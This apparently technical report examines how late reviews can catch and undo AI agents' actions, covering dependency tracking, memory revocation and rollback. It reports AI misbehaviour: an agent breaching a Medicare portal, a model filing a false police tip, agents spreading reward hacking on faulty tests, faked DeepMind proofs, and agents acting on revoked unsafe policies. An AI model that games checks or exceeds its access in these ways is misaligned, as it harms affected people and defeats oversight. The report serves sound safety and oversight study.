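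When reviewing runs after the fact, the 13 models scored between +32.3 and +51.3. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. In live review, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of five models, at +29.1. This score isn't comparable with +51.3 because it includes the 25 good runs, where there was nothing to fix, and a five-point penalty for each intervention. Four models did both kinds of review, and the next table compares their scores on the 62 failing runs alone, without the penalty.

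| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the result for GPT-6.1 Sol is too large to be explained by chance. The model tended to intervene too early. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or look up an order instead of correcting the action at hand, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to fix.

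For the other three models, hindsight made little measurable difference. All five live reviewers intervened in nearly every failing run, 306 times out of a possible 310, and in only 17 of 125 reviews of good runs. However, their one correction often failed to save a failing run.

A correction made with hindsight could also do harm. In one failed run, nine of the 13 models rewrote an email near the end, and the agent's success rate rose from one in five to at least four in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund just before the email. When restarted from that point, the agent had succeeded three times out of five with its original refund, but it always failed with the new one.

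The experiment can't show how often agents' steps should be overturned, because the researchers selected runs that failed. It also used small models as agents, in one simulated company, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single model. But it gives a reason to test a late reviewer's corrections before trusting them, especially irreversible ones.

### Code changes that get reverted

Software companies keep a record of some overturned approvals. A developer proposes a change, someone reviews it, and the company merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, developers may undo it with another change, called a revert.

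*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of changes labeled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the share that were reverts fell slightly. Individual developers' share of reverts also didn't rise after they started using AI. By the end, they made 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many changes overall.

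That is encouraging for anyone who wants to act on first verdicts, but people were also checking less. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically grew from about 19% to 84%. The pattern extends beyond one company. Across the 224 organizations covered in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of changes made without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes made with AI.

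Developers only revert a change if somebody notices a problem, so a company that checks less closely may record fewer reverts even if its code gets worse. The revert rate also falls for a while when the number of changes grows quickly, because nobody has had time to find the faults in the newest ones. Developers often repair a bad change with a further edit instead of a revert, and the rate doesn't count those repairs. It also leaves out faults that make the code harder to maintain but never cause an obvious failure.

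He and colleagues conclude only that the company saw no sudden drop in quality. The revert rate is best read as a minimum for the overturn rate, because it counts only the approvals that someone found to be wrong and chose to undo.

### Detection and disclosure

The delay in the hospital examples ranges from minutes to a few days. Two incidents from 2026 took about three months to reach the people affected. No reviewer had approved the harmful action itself in either case. The only first verdict was the companies' general permission for the agents to run.

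On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this group of cases as having minimal real-world impact. The false tip's impact was minimal because it was marked as spam; any later review by Anthropic would have come too late to stop detectives from acting on it.

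The other incident has a more detailed timeline, because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about it. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The delays in the table are based on dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

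| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: OpenAI finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Disclosure: OpenAI emails the responsible agency | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Confirmation: the agency verifies the weakness | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

The detection delay ends when the company running the agent learns what happened, and the disclosure delay ends when the people affected learn it. The two have different causes. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Reviewing runs sooner would have shortened the first delay, but not the next four weeks, when OpenAI knew about the weakness and the agency, the only party able to fix the portal, did not. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News'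 *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

The agency added its own delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the security team didn't find it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. For the manufacturer, a rejection at 15:00 helps only if the agent, or someone who can stop it, hears about it immediately.

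The false tip's timeline can't be broken down the same way because the dates cover only its beginning and end. Both incidents became news partly because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of typical delays. But they show that a verdict can come months late. A company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could lose the evidence before anyone looks for it.

A company's first investigation can be overturned too. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth, dating from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed a whole set of transcripts. The fourth incident wasn't among the original 141,000, so reading those more carefully would not have uncovered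 it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity.

### Whether the second reviewer is independent

Compliance probably sees the first reviewer's approval as soon as it opens the supplier's file. If that approval influences its decision, compliance will overturn fewer verdicts than it should, and the overturn rate will make the first reviewer look more accurate than they are.

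In breast screening in many European countries, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some second readers can see the first reader's decision, and others cannot. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women in England. The table shows how often the second reader recalled a woman attending her first screening.

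| First reader's decision | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers followed a recall more often when they could see the first reader's decision. Across all screenings, the two readers disagreed on 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when the second reader was blinded, and on 33.0% when not. A third reader or a group normally settles disagreements, so a recall misses that review when the second reader goes along with the first.

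Seeing a "no recall" decision made no difference. That is mildly reassuring for agent pipelines, where the late reviewer mostly sees approvals, which resemble "no recall" decisions. But in a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blinded double reading found 83% of cancers and unblinded double reading found 76%, although blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. That program had no third reader to settle disagreements, so the results may not carry over to programs that have one.

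The English comparison also has a weakness, because screening centers mostly chose either blinded or unblinded second reading and may have differed in other ways. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though first readers never had an earlier decision to see. Some of the apparent effect of blinding on recalls must therefore come from differences between the centers.

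Rank also seems to matter. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of X-rays from a Scottish service in which second readers could choose to look at the first decision. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did than with those who had less. The researchers saw no effect on how many cancers the service found, but it had only 11 readers, and the records didn't show who had looked at the first decision. If the manufacturer's first reviewer is a director and the compliance officer is new, the second verdict may add very little.

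*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in one Dutch region, adding a blinded second reader raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings. Recalls rose from 3.0% to 3.6%, so each extra cancer found came with six or seven false alarms. An independent compliance department would probably also reject some suppliers who had done nothing wrong.

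A weak second reviewer adds little, even when it works independently. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the automated check didn't see each other's answers, and their mistakes were nearly unrelated. Both missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Adding the testers' blocks would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands than the automated check did alone.

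In many agent pipelines, the first reviewer is a model. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect suggestions from an AI system swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced. Compliance could guard against this by recording its own verdict on the supplier before opening the first reviewer's notes. It could then read the notes to check for anything it missed, and log any change to its verdict separately.

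## How far dependent work spreads, and whether a revision reaches it

To correct everything that followed from the supplier's approval, the manufacturer also has to find the sales agent's promise of delivery in March. That promise relied on the schedule but does not appear in the purchasing agent's log.

People who want agents to act early usually assume that such a search will succeed. Databases mostly avoid the search by preventing cascading aborts.

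### Following the reads

The usual way to search is with a dependency graph. Each step is a node, and an edge runs from one step to another if the later step used the earlier one's result or went ahead because of it. The method has three parts:

1. While the agents work, the system records what each step read.
2. When a verdict changes, the system marks every step that read it.
3. The system then marks every step that read something from a marked step, and repeats this until it finds no more.

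In the manufacturer's case, part 2 marks the order, the deposit and the specification, which all relied directly on the approval. Part 3 adds the schedule, which the agent drew up from the order, and then the sales agent's promise. An order for steel from another supplier stays unmarked.

*From Events to Reasoning* (2026) gives an accounting example in which an agent calculates how long a company's customers take to pay. It averages two figures for the money customers owe, divides the average by the year's revenue and converts the result into days. If someone corrects the revenue figure, the ratio and the number of days need checking again, but the average does not. *TRW* (2026) proposes the same treatment for rescue schedules, where the choice of dock depends on which routes are passable, and the hospital arrival time depends on both the route and the meeting point. A revised report about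 a route changes only the plans that relied on that report.

The idea is about fifty years old. Charles Davies of IBM called it "spheres of control" and made it the subject of a 1978 paper. His earlier *Recovery semantics for a DB/DC system* describes a sphere of control as a boundary around a process, and applies it to any data-processing system, "whether man, machine, or both". *Transaction models (Chapter 4. Transaction processing book)* (2024), a blog summary of a database textbook, reports that Davies and his colleague L. A. Bjork began by studying how large organizations contain errors and recover from them. In their approach, the system contains an operation's effects for as long as someone might need to revoke it. It also records which operations depend on which, so that people can trace the history if data later turns out to be faulty.

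*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes Davies and Bjork's proposal for a "general ledger" that kept every past value and the chain of dependencies, so that a correction could reach each transaction that had used the wrong figure. Gray reports that the bookkeeping and expected slowness put off most people who looked at it, and that Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

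Overhead is a weaker objection to recording what each step read for agents than for databases. A busy database may handle thousands of tiny transactions a second, while an agent may take a few hundred steps in a day, and each step takes far more computation than recording what it read. Getting a complete record is harder than keeping the overhead low.

### Missing edges and unnecessary ones

If nobody recorded that the sales agent read the schedule, the search stops at the schedule and never reaches the promise. The missing edge is dangerous because it is hard to notice, since the promise stays in the customer's file and looks like any other.

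Missing dependency records matter more the further the work has spread. Suppose the system records each dependency with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. Along a single chain, a search from the approval then has a 90% chance of finding a result one link away, 73% at three links and 59% at five. A second route raises the chance. The deposit relied on the approval both directly and through the order, so the search has a 98% chance of finding it.

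Approvals are especially easy to leave out of the record, because later steps rarely copy anything from them. The purchase order contains part numbers and prices from other files, and depends on the approval only because a "yes" allowed the agent to write it. To capture this link, a system must record which decisions allowed each step to begin, as well as where the data in each document came from.

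One crude solution is to discard everything the agents did after 09:00. This removes every dependent step inside the pipeline, since no earlier step can have used the approval. But it also throws away six hours of sound work with other suppliers, just as compensating for everything in the agent's log would.

Even discarding only the dependent work can discard too much, because a conclusion may still hold when one of the reasons for it no longer does. For example, the sales agent's promise of delivery in March still holds if the factory already has enough parts in stock.

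*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a memory system built to make this distinction. In the paper's example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so an assistant concludes that a 3 pm review is feasible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. An ordinary memory system corrects the user's availability but keeps the conclusion about the review, because the user didn't mention the review in the new message.

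StateGraph reconstructs dependencies from the conversation. For each possible link, a language model judges whether the later conclusion would still hold if the earlier fact were false and all other evidence stayed the same. When a fact changes, StateGraph withdraws any conclusion that would not hold without it, unless it finds other support for that conclusion. If the fact only contributed to a conclusion, StateGraph marks that conclusion as uncertain. It leaves other conclusions alone.

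The researchers tested this on 50 cases. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of affected conclusions each system found with the share of its withdrawals that were correct.

| System | One link from the change | Two links | Three or more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem, the best of the existing systems tested | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |

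All three did worse on longer chains, which is consistent with the arithmetic about missing edges. When the researchers made StateGraph withdraw every conclusion it could reach, its rate of unnecessary withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

These figures are only a first indication. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, with 10 to 15 at each distance, and their surviving records don't include how many times they ran each system. The same model proposed the links, checked them and looked for other support, so it could make the same mistake three times. Its first step found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, and a pipeline that logs each read as it happens would have fewer dependencies to infer.

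### REVISE

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, designed such a pipeline for users who change their instructions while an agent is working. Their system wraps the agents' shared data to log which fields each step reads and whether the step uses each field as data or to decide what to do next. If the user changes the budget in a plan, REVISE can separate the steps that read the budget from those that read only the delivery dates.

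It gives each step one of five actions. The examples in the table show how these might apply to the manufacturer at 15:00.

| Action | Work it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Affected and still running | Planning warehouse space from the delivery schedule |
| Avoid | Affected and not yet started | Booking a truck to collect the parts |
| Recompute | Affected but still needed | Writing the purchase order, now for another supplier |
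| Continue | Unaffected and still running | Preparing the steel order |
| Reuse | Unaffected and finished | A price comparison for bolts |

REVISE's decisions to continue or reuse work are provisional, because a step it has classed as unaffected may still be running and may later read a changed field. So before any result becomes permanent, REVISE compares everything the step read with every change since the step began. It holds the step's staged effects until the step passes this check. Each check took less than 0.04 milliseconds in the researchers' tests, which supports the view that overhead is no longer the main obstacle.

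When the record has gaps, REVISE discards more work. If it can identify only the earliest conflict, it redoes everything from that point on in the workflow's order. If it can't identify that conflict, it restarts the whole task. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, the result was the same as a full restart. Discarding more work is the safe way to handle an unrecorded dependency, provided the system can detect that its record is incomplete.

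Qi and colleagues examined 5,825 real sessions between programmers and coding agents to find out whether corrections arrive early enough to save any work. In 118 of them, about 2%, the agent was observably working while a new message from the user was waiting for delivery. Half of the agents' overlapping replies finished within about 5.5 seconds of the message joining the queue, although one took 14 minutes.

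The researchers then read 30 of these cases closely and classed 20 as real revisions.

| How far the revision reached | Revisions |
|---|---|
| The whole workflow, or a single chain of steps | 3 |
| Mostly everything after a certain point | 10 |
| Apparently only one branch | 6 |
| No useful time to intervene | 1 |

A detailed graph would therefore have been clearly better than redoing everything after the conflict in only six of the 20. Even those six are uncertain, since the logs don't show every file and decision each branch relied on. The researchers chose the 30 cases to cover different types of revision, so the proportions may not hold for coding sessions in general.

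These corrections also came from users rather than reviewers. A user who types a correction is usually watching the agent and catches the mistake within seconds or minutes. Compliance answers after six hours, when the agent has finished most of the dependent steps and sent some of the results outside the company. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent would already have built on an approval when a late verdict arrived. With a six-hour delay, that would probably happen nearly every time.

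When REVISE had good records, it made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart in one application and 40.6% fewer in another. In the second, token use fell by only 7.9%, so most of the calls it avoided must have been small. In all 15,939 test runs, REVISE produced the same result as a run that used the latest version, and it let no outdated effect through. About 15,000 of those runs came from a single load test, and the tests did not cover crashes or systems spread over several machines.

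The test closest to a reviewer's reversal used five workloads based on recorded code reviews, and the researchers chose when the reviewer's objection arrived. REVISE redid 12.9% less work than a system that repeated everything after the conflict, but the total time was about the same. This is still a modest saving, because repeated work costs money even when it runs in parallel without adding delay.

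### Policies that agents follow after their revocation

After the affected records are found, agents still need to stop using them. When the manufacturer's agents look up the supplier in a shared memory next week, they should act on the 15:00 rejection.

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it, so that people can later check which rule applied when. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the engineering example of a design that changes while a simulation of the old version is still running. The result remains a true record of the old design, but it can't count as evidence for the new one. The system therefore has to keep the record and stop agents from relying on it.

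Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems do this. They gave each system a revoked policy that permitted something harmful and a current policy that prohibited it. One revoked policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then queried the memory system with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action based on what it retrieved. They used nine scenarios and nine language models, with ten trials of each combination.

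Revocation failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded it.** When the researchers described the change in ordinary text, Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both policies without marking the old one.
- **The system recorded it but hid the mark.** Zep returned the old policy without its status, so an application had no way to filter it out.
- **The system showed the mark but returned the old policy anyway.** Graphiti did this by default, and Mem0 did it when the researchers switched off its usual filter.

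In the tests of Graphiti and the unfiltered Mem0, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. The agents saw only the text of the two policies, with no dates or marks, so they couldn't tell which one applied. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. Removing marked entries before the agents saw them reduced it to zero.

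The 43.1% overstates the risk for a company that uses these products with their normal settings. Mem0's filter is on by default, and Cognee and LangMem deleted the old policy when the researchers entered the change in each system's own format. Agents also took the unsafe action less often in scenarios where their instructions separately prohibited it (12.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% in the others), although the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways. The tests are better evidence that a company can record a revision correctly and still fail to enforce it than of how often this would happen.

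The filter also stopped working once agents wrote down their own decisions. Suppose an agent relies on a revoked policy to approve a release and saves a note of the approval in shared memory. The note is new and unmarked, so the filter lets it through. When Shen and colleagues stored such notes directly in Graphiti, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs even with the filter on, and the rate rose to 83.1% by the third later agent. When the notes went through Graphiti's normal intake, which kept few of them, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

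The filter removes the revoked policy, but the memory again has no edge linking the policy to the decision it produced. If the memory recorded that edge, it could mark both the policy and the decision.

In another experiment, three agents shared one memory. The first acted, the second reviewed the matter, and the third planned the next task. The reviewer never saw the first agent's proposal. Even so, when the first agent took the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 81.7% of runs if the first agent kept no journal, and in 96.3% if it did. Filtering every agent's reads prevented all the unsafe actions.

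Compliance can review a supplier without seeing the first reviewer's notes, as blinded second readers do in breast screening, and still not be independent. If both reviewers look up the supplier in the same memory, they can both rely on the same outdated rule.

### Work that agents imitate

Agents can also learn from a step without using its result. Suppose other purchasing agents see that the first agent got a supplier approved by skipping a question on the application. They may do the same with their own suppliers, and no order or schedule would connect those applications to the first.

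*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions told them not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

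Vaid then varied the recorded verdict on the same cheat. When the cheat was marked "accepted", 96% of agents cheated. When an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents may cheat because they treat acceptance as permission. But the record also showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and that method remained available to them after a rejection.

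Corrections worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the record showed no verdict, compared with 82% if it already showed "accepted". The effect of a provisional approval that other agents can see may therefore be hard to undo, even if the reversal reaches every agent. Labeling the approval "awaiting final verdict" might help, though Vaid did not test that label.

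A dependency graph would help only partly here. In the experiment where Vaid examined the cheaters' code, all of it was original, so a search for copied work would have found nothing. A log of reads would show which agents had opened the record, including the honest ones, so the manufacturer could use it to decide which applications to recheck, but not which to reject.

Agents also carried the cheating over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. After a reversal, handing the work to a new agent may be safer than correcting the old one.

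The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

Cheating also spread among a group of research agents at Google DeepMind, though no one had planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to make a mathematical statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The automatic checker accepted the fake proofs, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found them. According to Vaid, some of the agents reported the cheating but had no tools to stop its spread.

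### Where errors enter

How much work a late verdict has to correct also depends on when the mistake occurs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In the runs where they could measure it, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible after a median gap of another 67% of the run.

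In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. If a reviewer had later rejected the renaming, an administrator could have changed the name back, but the agent would have gone on waiting unless the revision also corrected its assumption that Alex had received the question.

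The agents often had the information they needed to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Someone or something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. That last result partly reflects the sample, which included only failed runs. A run in which an agent fully corrected its mistake would usually have succeeded.

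The researchers also judged which safeguards would have detected each error and been able to act on it. More than one safeguard could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Terms of the task fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking assumptions against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Rules for ending a run that has stalled | 40% |
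| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

Recording sources was the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard. Many of the errors in those runs were invented facts, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have kept out. The source records would also supply edges for a dependency graph.

These percentages are judgments about what might have worked, because nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked a sample of it. Some runs did have an earlier human label for where the error began, and the model's choice was within one step of that label in 59% of them.

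Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In four, the error had spread into shared records that restoring one agent would not correct. In the other 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated the mistake. Similarly, if the purchasing agent restarts from 09:00 with the same criteria for choosing suppliers, it may pick another one that compliance will reject for the same reason. The manufacturer therefore has to tell the agent why compliance rejected the first supplier.

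## How much of an agent's work can be undone

Suppose the manufacturer has found everything that followed from the supplier's approval, including the sales agent's promise of delivery in March. How much the company can repair depends on the kinds of action involved and on what it prepared beforehand.

### Protected and real actions

In the same 1981 paper that discusses the ledger of dependencies, Gray sorted the actions in a transaction by what the system must do about them if the transaction aborts. The system can ignore an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo a protected action, such as changing a database record. Nobody can undo a real action, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he added the example of drilling a hole in metal.

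Gray illustrates the difference with the Greek hero Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth. The string worked like a log, because Theseus could follow it to undo his journey in. But following it could not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

A database lists real actions and carries them out only when the transaction commits, the same precaution as output commit. Gray saw that this fails for longer tasks, such as a travel agent's bookings with several companies, because each company considers its booking complete. Canceling the trip then requires a compensation for each booking, as in a saga. If all else fails, Gray suggests, the compensation might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

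Whether an action can be undone also depends on preparation. When an agent overwrites a file, the change can be reversed only if somebody kept the old version.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for putting things back exactly as they were:

- Somebody saved the complete earlier state, or the system keeps a history of it.
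- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The draft purchase order meets all three conditions. Removing a colleague's access to a folder may fail the second if the agent has no authority to grant access, even if it has a complete log of the old permissions. The deposit also fails the second, because the supplier has to send the money back. A saved copy of the specification does not help meet the third.

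Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes. The examples in the table apply them to the purchasing agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act | Comparing prices in the company's own files |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft order |
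| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Paying a deposit that is refundable for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Paying a deposit with no agreed refund terms |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act without a person's authorization | Sending the confidential specification |

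An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A system can lower an edit's class to R1 by saving a copy first, but only if it confirms before the edit that the copy exists. It can never lower the class of a disclosure.

The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. A $2 million deposit might be refundable for a $50 fee, and so belong in R2, but the company could still miss its payroll while it waits for the money.

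*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) uses only two classes. An action is reversible if the system can restore the earlier state from its own copy without anyone else's cooperation, and irreversible otherwise. Two classes are easier to apply than five, but they count both a refundable deposit and a leaked specification as irreversible. The five classes separate these cases, but someone has to judge whether the refund terms are good enough.

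### What 536 tools can undo

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Share | Tools Sufi rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
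| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Most of the tools only look things up. Of the 203 that change something, the registry puts 57% in R4 and only 15% in R1.

These shares are rough, because Sufi's ratings matched the registry for only 75 of the 148 tools. The check also wasn't independent. Waghmare and Sufi wrote the registry with help from AI, and for 139 of the tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. They don't present the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

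Sufi gave 67 tools a higher class than the registry did, and six a lower one. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, he agreed about one and put 15 in R2, ten in R3 and five in R4. The registry's classes are lower partly because it doesn't count incidental notifications. If an agent edits a shared document and the software emails everyone who follows it, the agent can restore the text, but the followers have already read the email. A reviewer who counts the email will put the edit in a higher class. A company that lets agents take "restorable" steps freely should therefore check what else each tool does.

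The registry's tool counts also don't reflect how often agents use each tool. An agent that spends its day editing private files could undo nearly all of its work, even if most of the tools available to it had irreversible effects.

### When a restored file erases a colleague's work

Restoring a saved copy can also erase later work. Suppose the purchasing agent adds the new supplier's delivery dates to the factory's planning notes at 10:00, and a planner corrects the holiday dates in another paragraph at noon. After the rejection, the company wants to remove the first change and keep the second, but restoring the copy saved before 10:00 would remove both.

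Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest restores the saved copy regardless of any later changes. A more cautious method restores it only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit.

The remaining method, a three-way merge, compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after the edit, and now. The agent made the changes between the first two versions, and everybody else made the changes between the last two. The program removes the agent's changes and keeps the others. If the agent and someone else changed the same line, the program leaves the file alone so that a person can decide.

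| Since the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

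The results were the same for all four test files. If the test had only compared the restored file with the original, the first method would have passed every time, even when it destroyed a colleague's work.

Sagas avoid the same fault when cancelling a seat reservation by subtracting it from the current total instead of restoring the old total. Gray described this method for sums in 1981 and added that nobody knew how far it could extend. A three-way merge extends it to text, at least where people edit different passages.

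But the merge compares only wording. If the planner's new paragraph said that the factory needed no overtime in March because the new supplier would deliver on the 2nd, the merge would remove the delivery date and keep the plan that relied on it. The company would still need a record of dependencies to find that paragraph. The experiment also used small test files and made the edits one after another, so it doesn't show what happens if a colleague is typing during the repair.

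### Code, tables and unfinished drafts

Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on Git and on SQLite, a small database program. Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved version in a project's history) worked in the ordinary case. However, when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

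A worse failure occurred when another contributor had committed after the agent. The command steps back one commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk. A simple guard prevented this by checking whether the latest commit was the agent's and leaving the history unchanged if it wasn't.

In SQLite, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. The repair deleted the table, which returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the user's row. With another tool, the standard rollback command did nothing, because the tool had made its change permanent before reporting back to the agent. The researchers' program could still repair the change using saved values. It restored the old value only if the record still held the agent's value, so it did not overwrite any later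 correction.

The same action can also have different outcomes in different software. The researchers typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab recovered all of an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but none of it in Safari. If the page saved each change on the computer, the whole draft came back in all three browsers. An unsaved draft in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. The registry puts closing a tab in R3, which is too strict for the page that saves every change and perhaps too lenient for the unsaved formatted draft.

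Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results can't be used to estimate how often repairs fail in practice. They are still a reason for a company to rehearse repairs on its own systems, including after someone else has done later work there.

### Rollback in research on agents

Few researchers have built or tested recovery for agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on such agents and related subjects. Only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery from errors in stored information succeeded or what resources it required.

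The count of 27 is an estimate. When a second person classified a sample of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world. The survey describes the last kind as rarer than the total suggests, but the manufacturer needs that kind for its deposit. Interest in rollback is growing, with the share of works offering it rising from zero before 2025 to 9.5% among works from 2026.

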